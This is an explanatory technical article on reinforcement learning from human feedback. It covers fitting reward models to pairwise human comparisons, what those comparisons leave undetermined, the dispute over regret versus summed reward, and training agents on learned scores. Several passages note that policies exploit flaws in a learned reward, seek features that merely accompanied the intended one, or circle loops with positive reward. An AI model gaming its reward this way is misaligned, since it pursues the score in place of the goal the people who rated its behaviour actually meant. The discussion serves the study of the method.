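# Training an agent on a reward function learned from human preferences, and when that reward holds for unseen trajectories

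## What learning a reward from preferences involves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People look at pairs of examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one in each pair. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each example, and the system then trains to earn high scores. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a standard stage in training language models.

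People judge only a small fraction of the agent's interactions with its environment, less than 1% in the experiments that gave the method its modern form. The reward model scores the rest, including behaviour the agent had not yet produced when people made their comparisons. The central question about the method is whether those scores match what people would have chosen.

### Agents, policies and rewards

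Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. In a standard exercise called the mountain car, a car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. At each step, the agent observes the car's position and speed and picks one of three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right, or neither. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. A trajectory records every observation and action in one run, in order. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses a version of the mountain car in which a run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

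The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. A designer might set it to 1 when the car reaches the top and to 0 at all other times. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a car that reaches the top at step 100 earns a return of about 0.37, and one that gets there at step 200 earns about 0.13, so reaching the top sooner earns a higher return even though the reward function has no term for time. A learning algorithm runs the policy many times and shifts it towards the actions that led to higher returns. Eventually the car backs up the left-hand slope to gain speed for climbing the hill.

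The same terms apply to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy is the language model itself. Given the post and the summary so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A trajectory is the prompt (the post) together with the full response (the summary).

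A summary written token by token is a sequence of up to 48 actions, but the usual practice is to treat the whole response as a single action with a single score at the end. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. The model responds to a random prompt, the reward model returns one number and the episode ends. This is natural because people judge finished summaries, so their choices carry no direct information about which word earned the preference. Also, nothing happens in the world between one token and the next. The new state is the old text with a token added, whereas every push on the mountain car changes its speed in ways that the agent has to discover. The optimiser still works token by token. For Stiennon and colleagues, each token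 is a time step, the reward model's score arrives after the last one, and there is no discounting.

### Why people compare

The mountain car is an easy case because its goal can be written in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. One of the paper's tasks was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. Anyone can tell a backflip from a fall, but it is unclear how to write a formula over joint positions and velocities that rewards a backflip. Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

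People can also convey a goal by demonstrating it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of the task done well, but this requires someone who can do the task, and no person can demonstrate a backflip in Hopper's body. Akrour and colleagues had the same problem with swarms of small robots. The target behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, and the expert can neither design a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. The expert can still say which of two attempts went better.

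Scoring every step by hand would take too much human time, since deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They found clips more useful than single frames, because a rater needs a moment to understand the situation. They used clips of one to two seconds, which raters judged in three to five seconds on average.

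Each comparison records only which clip the person judged better, not how much better or why. Training the reward model means inferring the rest from hundreds or thousands of comparisons, using an assumption about how people choose.

### The loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three linked processes.

1. The agent acts. Its policy produces trajectories, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the rewards that the current reward model predicts.

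2. People compare. The system picks pairs of segments from those trajectories and shows them as short clips. The person marks one as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair stays out of the data.

3. The reward model catches up. Supervised learning refits it to all the comparisons so far, using a loss function based on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preferring one item to the other.

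The agent produces trajectories, people compare clips from them, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward function. These steps run asynchronously. The first clips come from a policy with random weights, so the earliest comparisons are between clips of aimless movement. People are asked for new comparisons less often as training goes on.

For language models the loop is slower and often incomplete. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons to labelers in large batches and retrained between batches. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models with only supervised training, and some came from policies already trained on a learned reward. During reinforcement learning, they therefore scored a policy that had produced few or none of the comparisons used to train the reward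 model.

In control tasks, people compare clips that last a second or two, and the reward model is trained on those judgements to score every step of much longer trajectories. For a language model, people compare whole responses, which are also what the reward model scores.

### From ranked robots to language models

Attempts to learn from human advice go back to the 1990s, when one agent learned to integrate advice that people wrote in a programming language (*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, 2024). Work leading to the present method began with *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011). In that paper, a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm uses the rankings to learn an estimate of the return, which the robot then uses to build new policies.

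That estimate was a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spent in each "sensori-motor state", a cluster of similar sensor and motor readings. A state that no demonstration had yet reached got a weight of zero, so the learned return gave the robot no reason to try anything new. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a separate bonus for policies that differed from the earlier ones. The zero weights made this early form of the problem with unseen behaviour unusually easy to see. A neural network gives unfamiliar behaviour some score, with no indication that the score is a guess.

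*APRIL*, by the same researchers a year later, replaced the bonus with a rule that selects the next demonstration by its expected usefulness. On the mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment, it needed about 15 rankings to match an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started from an expert's trajectory. The rankings came from a program that favoured whichever trajectory did better on a fixed criterion. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, asked a simulated expert to compare short snippets instead of whole runs. The two snippets started from the same state and in most tasks lasted ten steps.

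Christiano and colleagues took the basic loop from Akrour and the use of short clips from Wilson. They replaced hand-coded features with neural networks, allowed the two clips to start from different states, and collected comparisons from real people with no special expertise. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times the human effort.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models, training them to summarise text and to continue it in a given style. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised the labelers more closely. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the approach from single tasks to following instructions in general. About 40 contractors supplied the data for their InstructGPT models, which were built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter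 version to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### The assumption and its three cases

All of these systems use the same inference. On the pairs people compared, the reward model usually gives the higher score to the trajectory they preferred, so one concludes that it will also correctly rank the trajectories that only the trained policy will produce, both against one another and against what the policy did before. Stiennon and colleagues present this conclusion as a hope, and add that it is unclear how far one can optimise against a reward model before its evaluations become useless.

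The same set of preferences can fit more than one reward function. Suppose every clip in a set of mountain car comparisons shows the car on the right-hand slope, and people always prefer the clip in which it gets higher. A reward for height and a reward for being further to the right both fit these comparisons perfectly. But on the left-hand slope, where the car has to go to gather speed, climbing increases the first reward and decreases the second, and the data contain no comparison that separates them.

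Training a policy on the reward model pushes the policy toward such gaps, because training favors any trajectory that scores well, whether the trajectory is good or the reward model is wrong about it. In many other prediction problems, such gaps do little harm because the model is rarely used on the cases that fall into them.

Discussions of whether a reward model "generalises" often run together three different cases:

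- New pairs from the training distribution. These are comparisons that nobody used for fitting but that come from the same mix of policies and prompts. A held-out validation set tests this case.

- New trajectories from the policy in training. The task is the same, but the policy has moved since people made their comparisons.

- New tasks or environments. The prompts, the physics or the goal itself has changed.

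Stiennon and colleagues measured something close to each of them, using their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Summaries under comparison | Closest case | Reward model agrees with labelers | Labelers agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, supervised model | New pairs | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Reddit posts, policy trained on the learned reward | New trajectories | 62.3% | 60.4% |
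| News articles, supervised model | New task | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The drop from 69.7% to 62.3% may partly reflect the reward model becoming less accurate on the new policy's summaries. But labelers also agreed with one another much less on those pairs, probably because the summaries were closer in quality. The labelers' agreement rate has a standard error of almost six points, so we can't tell whether the reward model does better or worse than a typical labeler.

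The test was also mild. The data for this reward model already included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from earlier policies that had trained on a learned reward. Both summaries in each test pair came from the same policy, so the 62.3% measures how well the reward model ranks the new summaries against each other, not against the old ones. The switch to news articles, which looks like the biggest change in the table to a human reader, reduced accuracy less than the change of policy did.

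Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of new labelers. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labelers, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training. This is reassuring about new people from the same pool of contractors, but it isn't evidence about new trajectories.

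### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of the distance between a trained policy and its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference policy, normally the model as it was before training on the learned reward. The definition, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, is

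KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt. Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. If the trained policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9. Swapping the two policies can change the divergence. In the two-response example, it becomes 0.511.

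In practice, the divergence can be much larger. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 14 from its supervised starting point. This means the summaries it writes are, on a geometric average, e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million) times as probable under the trained policy as under the original one. For a 40-token summary, that is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

KL divergence measures only how far a policy is from the reference policy. The reward model can rank trajectories from one policy accurately and those from another inaccurately, even if both policies are equally far from the reference. Its accuracy depends on coverage, meaning how well the trajectories people compared represent the ones the policy now produces.

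### Current uses

Human preferences are one of several sources of reward now used to train language models. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, assigns preference training mainly to style and to "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used no reward model, because a program could check the answer to every training prompt unambiguously and noise from a reward model could have dominated the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy exploits flaws in a learned reward more easily. It reserves learned rewards for tasks such as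 open-ended helpfulness, where no program can catch a wrong score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option for such tasks, the rubric, which splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the results add up to a single reward that depends heavily on how good the judge is.

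## Fitting a reward function to human comparisons

A reward model starts with random weights, so its first scores don't reflect human preferences. Fitting adjusts the weights until the scores predict which of two segments a person will choose. This requires a rule that turns two scores into a prediction and a loss that measures how wrong the prediction was.

### From scores to a loss

In a control task, the reward model gives a number to every time step. Adding up the numbers over each segment gives two sums, R₁ and R₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person prefers segment 1 is

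P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ − R₂ grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compares this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. For a language model, R₁ and R₂ are the scores of two whole responses to the same prompt.

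The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one comparison, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. Minimising the total over all comparisons makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the model.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 1.5 for segment 1 and 0.5 for segment 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person chooses segment 1 is P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the person chooses segment 1, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person chooses segment 2, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each segment, so the loss is 0.813.

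Training then takes a gradient step, a small change to the network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The answer (1, 0.5 or 0) minus the predicted probability gives the direction and strength of the push on the difference R₁ − R₂.

| Person's answer | Loss | Push on R₁ − R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 is better | 0.313 | +0.269 |
| Equally good | 0.813 | −0.231 |
| Segment 2 is better | 1.313 | −0.731 |

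A comparison changes the reward model more when the model gave the human's choice a low probability. Training pushes the predicted reward at every time step in a segment equally, because the loss depends only on the sum of those rewards. If a robot falls over in the last few steps of a clip and the clip loses the comparison, the predicted rewards for the harmless steps before the fall are pushed down as much as those for the fall itself. The model can learn to single out the fall only if other comparisons include similar harmless steps without it.

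People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example, this changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The change matters more for confident predictions. With a difference of 10, one wrong keypress would give the plain model a loss of about 10. If the model allows for random answers, its predictions can't exceed 0.95, so the loss from a single answer is at most about 3.

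### Practical choices

Segment length is a trade-off between the rater's time and the detail of the answer. Christiano and colleagues found that longer segments were more helpful per segment but less helpful per frame. Beyond a certain length, the time raters needed grew in proportion to segment length. They used the shortest segments in that range, which were 25 time steps in Atari games and between 15 and 60 in the robot tasks. These segments may have been too short for Qbert, where the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level.

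Allowing ties keeps random guesses out of the data. In Atari games, often neither clip contains any points, and a tie trains the model to give both clips about the same total reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of robot learning, discouraged ties. Its five volunteers saw each clip's true return above the animation to help them with close calls. This gives cleaner labels, but it works only in experiments where the true reward is already known.

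A network can memorise a few hundred comparisons, so researchers hold some back to check for overfitting. They also need a penalty on large weights or large rewards, because if people always prefer the same kind of clip, the model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores without changing the ranking. Doubling the difference in the example from 1 to 2 cuts the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.018. Christiano and colleagues tuned their penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons within a set range of multiples of the training loss. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, penalised large rewards and sudden jumps in reward between one step and the next. They held out 35 of their 350 comparisons. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error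 of almost eight percentage points, which is precise enough to detect gross overfitting but not to choose between two decent models.

Before training the agent, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, because the comparisons don't determine the rewards' zero point and reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards.

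For text, the reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. It needs a single pass per response, and its rankings are consistent, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Alternatively, a language model can write an assessment that ends with a grade or a verdict. Developers can read the assessment, and can change the criteria by editing the instructions instead of collecting new comparisons. But writing an assessment takes far more computation than outputting a score, and repeated runs can give the same response different grades. Verdicts on pairs can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no reward function can fit. The written assessment also may not be the real cause of the grade.

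### How often people agree

Raters disagree often enough to limit the measured accuracy of any reward model. In Ouyang et al.'s work on InstructGPT, the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. In Stiennon et al.'s work on summarization, raters agreed about 60% to 71% of the time, depending on which summaries they compared.

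A reward model's maximum accuracy in predicting a labeler's choices can be higher than the rate at which two labelers agree. The best possible model predicts the more popular choice on every pair. Suppose that 84% of labelers would make the popular choice on each pair. Two of them then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, while the best model matches a single labeler 84% of the time. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, the best model's accuracy equals the agreement rate. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched their training labelers 72.4% of the time, so they could be at the maximum or about 11 points below it. To find out, several labelers would have to judge each pair.

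For control tasks, Christiano and colleagues instead compared human answers with those of a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. For one four-legged robot, human answers were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

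### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes, several reward functions can fit the data. Whether this matters depends on how those functions differ.

The simplest case is an added constant. If two segments have the same length, adding 2 to the reward at every step raises both sums equally, so the preference probability stays the same. This does no harm when all runs last equally long. But suppose the mountain car gets −1 per step until it reaches the top, where the run ends. Adding 2 turns this into +1 per step, and the best policy is now to stay in the valley for as long as possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They solved it by including segments in which the run ends early, followed by steps with zero reward. Comparing these with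 other segments determines the constant.

For a language model, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt also cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and fit the comparisons equally well. The policy would still learn the right answer to each prompt, but nobody could tell from the scores whether it handles cooking better than law.

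Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, is a less obvious case. Take any function Φ of the state, such as the car's height, and add its change to the reward at each step:

new reward = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Without discounting, the additions over a whole run sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, whatever happened in between. Two runs from the bottom of the valley to the top gain the same amount, so comparing them gives no information about the addition. Ng and colleagues proved that this form of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although it can make them easier or harder to learn. When short clips end at different heights, the additions no longer cancel, so comparisons give information about them.

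Skalse and colleagues generalised this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). For different kinds of data, they worked out which changes to a reward function would go undetected, and which of those changes are harmless because they do not affect the policy trained on that reward.

When two features always occur together in the compared segments, a reward model can fit the comparisons and still score new trajectories wrongly. Suppose a reward model weights two features that are equal in every compared segment, with values (3, 3) in one segment and (1, 1) in another. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all score these segments 3 and 1, so all three fit the comparisons equally well. If the trained policy then produces a trajectory with features (0, 10), the three reward functions score it 0, 10 and 5.

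More comparisons of the same kind won't help, and neither will a held-out set, because the features are equal there too. The training procedure therefore determines the weights. A penalty on squared weights favors (0.5, 0.5) because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1, not because anyone's preferences support those weights. Researchers have seen simulated robots learn to seek a feature that merely accompanied the intended one.

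People could settle such cases by giving reasons. Nayak and colleagues had people compare the routes of a simulated off-road robot and tag each choice with labels such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network learns to predict both the choice and the tags, and the loss on the tags has a fifth of the weight of the loss on the choice. If safe routes were always short in the clips, a tag could show whether the person cared about safety or length. But the tags affect the reward only through the internal representation that both predictions share, so the reward could still depend on the wrong feature. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs when the learned reward was added to a hand-written one, compared with 67.5% for the hand-written reward alone. This difference measures the effect of the whole learned reward, so it doesn't show how much the tags contributed.

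### Do people judge clips by summed reward?

The fit also assumes that people choose between clips by the reward collected inside each one, but Knox and colleagues argue that they don't. In one of their examples, an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip the agent heads for the goal, and in another it heads away. Both sums are −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, although nearly everybody would pick the clip where the agent heads for the goal.

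Their alternative is that people judge by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available. Write V(s) for the highest return the agent could still earn from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, for the two steps in the wrong direction and the two needed to come back. With these values, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. When chance affects the results, the definition of regret uses the expected value of each action, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

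Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based answers contain more information. If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments of a given length are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The segments with zero regret are exactly those made up of optimal actions, and they rank highest, so the ranking reveals the best actions in every state.

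If people judge by summed reward, their comparisons can provide too little information in three situations: when the added constant matters because tasks vary in length, when segments last a single step and so don't reveal the discount factor, and when answers contain no noise. As an example of the third, suppose a person can choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a prize and a loss of 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, but a person who ranks outcomes without error gives the same ranking of prize, safety and loss whether the prize is 9 or 11. Noisy answers would help, because people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value. Skalse and colleagues are wary of relying on this, since it works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

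I would put less weight on the proof for regret than on the failures of summed reward.

It assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is much of what the comparisons are meant to reveal. It also requires comparing every possible pair of segments, so it gives no guarantee about unseen ones.

Knox and colleagues gathered more direct evidence from people. They built a grid on which a delivery van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a small amount per move. Subjects learned these values as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves and then compared clips of three moves. The researchers dropped subjects who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 of 143 people and 1,812 preferences. Because they knew the true reward, they could compute how well each account predicted the choices.

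| How people are assumed to judge | Loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.693 |
| By summed reward | 0.620 |
| By regret | 0.573 |
| By a fitted mix of start value, summed reward and end value | 0.548 |

Summed reward closes half the gap in loss between random guessing and the fitted mix, and regret closes about five-sixths. In the mix, the value of the clip's final state had 0.94 times as much weight as the reward inside the clip, and the value of the starting state had about half as much, with a negative sign. Allowing for a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the losses.

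The gap may be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two accounts disagree. The gap also mattered less for the resulting policies. Both methods always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, though the regret method did so more often with about 90 or fewer. But the summed-reward method did worse than a policy that moved at random until the researchers added pairs designed for it, including some with runs that ended early.

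### What the model learns if people judge by regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the model is fitted as if they judged by summed reward. The model then learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other, by the amount of return that action gives up. The optimal advantage equals the true reward with potential-based shaping, using V as the potential. Used as a reward, it has the same optimal policies as the true reward and is easier to learn from, which may explain why the standard method works so well even though its assumption describes people poorly.

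Errors in the learned function can spoil this. If any loop back to a starting point has a positive total reward, the agent can circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has an incentive to end the run, even in a task where it should carry on. In 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, using the function as a reward gave a different result from taking its highest-scoring action. The loop totals correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75 runs.

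An advantage also depends on the environment in which people made their judgements. Suppose people prefer clips in which the mountain car backs up the left-hand slope, because they know it needs the run-up. The model learns to reward moving left. If the car later gets an engine strong enough to climb without a run-up, the learned reward still favours going left first, whereas a reward for reaching the top remains correct.

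### Judgements that depend on beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, agree that people consider what happens after a clip ends, but object that the regret model assumes they predict it correctly. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip of the robot moving left. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the person's predictions are correct will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

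Their model scores a clip by its summed reward plus the person's guess about the value of its final state. They fit the reward and the guess as separate functions and train the agent only on the reward. They prove that this recovers a suitable reward even if the guess is wrong, under two axioms about how people's choices relate to their goals. The method also works for people who judge by summed reward alone, since their guess is zero everywhere.

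The evidence so far comes from simulation. On a grid of 25 squares, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two simulated people with the same goal and different beliefs. Bringing the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small problem. Fewer are needed when both trajectories in a pair end in the same state, because the guesses cancel. The human data from the delivery grid don't settle the dispute, because the fitted weight on the starting state was about halfway between zero, as in this model, and the full weight it has under regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has since adopted Marklund and Van Roy's model, while *SP3O* (2026) proposes another that lies between summed reward and regret.

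People's expectations also depend on how capable they think the agent is. A fast route along a cliff is the better choice for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some people a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked both groups to compare the same clips. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving (p = 0.015, 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

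If judgements are this easy to move, researchers can try changing how people judge instead of changing the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught some subjects to judge by summed reward and others by regret. Both groups moved towards the rule they had learned (p < 0.01). When subjects learned the rule on one grid and gave preferences on another, the training in summed reward carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out. So a reward model fitted to such data depends partly on the instructions its raters received.

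### Whole responses and unfinished ones

The dispute over regret mostly doesn't matter for a language model that answers a single prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the start values cancel, the end values are zero, and only the difference in reward remains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes the same equivalence for full trajectories that share a start and an end, provided that actions have predictable results.

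The same dispute arises when people judge something unfinished. A clarifying question in the middle of a conversation may have little value in itself but greatly improve the next answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about partial chains of reasoning, which people judge by imagining how they will continue. Developers have often trained chat models as though the conversation ended with each reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because rewards are meant to be summed over the conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for what a reply makes possible later.

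## Training the agent on the learned reward

Researchers train an agent on the fitted reward model by replacing the environment's reward with the model's score. The rest of the reinforcement learning algorithm stays much the same. The algorithm has no access to the comparisons, so a score affects the policy in the same way whether it is based on hundreds of human judgements or is a guess.

### Scoring every step in control tasks

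In a control task, the return is the sum of the reward model's scores over the whole run, so nearly all of it comes from steps that no human has judged.

The environment can reveal part of the goal. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about falling from the ending alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues removed such endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screens, so that the agent could learn what to do only from comparisons of its behavior.

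They trained the agent with policy-gradient methods. The agent runs its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the return was than the policy's average from that state. (The optimal advantage in the previous section compares an action with the best one instead.) The update is

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(action | state)

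which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable.

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent with A2C for the Atari games and with TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, for the robots. Both algorithms learn from trajectories that the current policy has just produced and then discard them, which suits a reward function that keeps changing as people answer more questions. With TRPO they adjusted a bonus for random actions, since small updates can leave the agent exploring too little when the reward changes. They rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games, where the smaller scale let them keep the algorithm settings they used with the real game rewards.

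Other algorithms save every step in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, so they need far less experience. But the stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. An early model might have given a step 0.8 where the newest one gives −0.3, and an agent that learns from both models' rewards is training on conflicting reward functions. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by rescoring the whole buffer each time the reward model changed. On a walking task for a simulated four-legged robot, rescoring alone improved performance considerably.

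The full method of Lee and colleagues also had the agent explore widely before any comparisons were made. In three locomotion tasks, it used 1,400 answers from a program and matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. They also taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 human comparisons, while the 2017 experiment had used 900. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) still uses rescoring, in this case for a traffic-light controller, with comparisons from a language model instead of people. Rescoring makes the stored rewards consistent with one another, but they are only as correct as the latest reward model.

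### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the agent. This let them compare the agent's performance with that of an agent trained on the true reward. They could also compare human answers with answers that a program computed from the true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well on average as one trained on the true reward, but its performance varied more between runs. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest this was because the learned reward also gave positive scores to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent got useful feedback earlier.

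The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match or approach training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agent trained on the program's answers eventually reached similar scores, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a lot but never matched training on the true reward. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, often giving results similar to those from 40% fewer program answers.

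Human answers made the biggest difference in Qbert and Enduro. In Qbert, the agent trained on them did not get past the first level. Enduro is a racing game in which the player scores by passing cars, and an agent acting at random rarely passes one. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained by the standard algorithm on the true reward.

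The researchers also made comparisons themselves to teach behaviours that have no existing reward function. Hopper learned to do its backflip, land upright and repeat it. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background confused it.

Later methods need far fewer comparisons, but these results are still informative because the researchers measured the trained policy by its true reward, which directly tests whether the learned reward worked on new trajectories. The conditions were favourable because people kept comparing new clips throughout training. Agents did much worse when all the comparisons were collected at the start.

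### A navigation study from 2026

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) trained camera-guided robots to keep clear of obstacles. For each of 187,920 scenes from recorded robot journeys, the team generated a set of four possible paths: the recorded one, two rotated copies, and one that took account of which side an annotator wanted the robot to favour. Eight people compared the paths, with two judging each scene, which produced 1.1 million comparisons. The annotators agreed 79.3% of the time.

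The reward model scores a whole planned path, given the camera image. It picked the path people preferred in 87.7% of validation comparisons and 83.0% of comparisons from held-out journeys. Because a path is a short list of coordinates, the researchers could calculate how moving each point would change the score and train the policy directly on that gradient, rather than estimating it by trial and error. They also penalized the squared distance between the policy's path and the one the original policy would have chosen.

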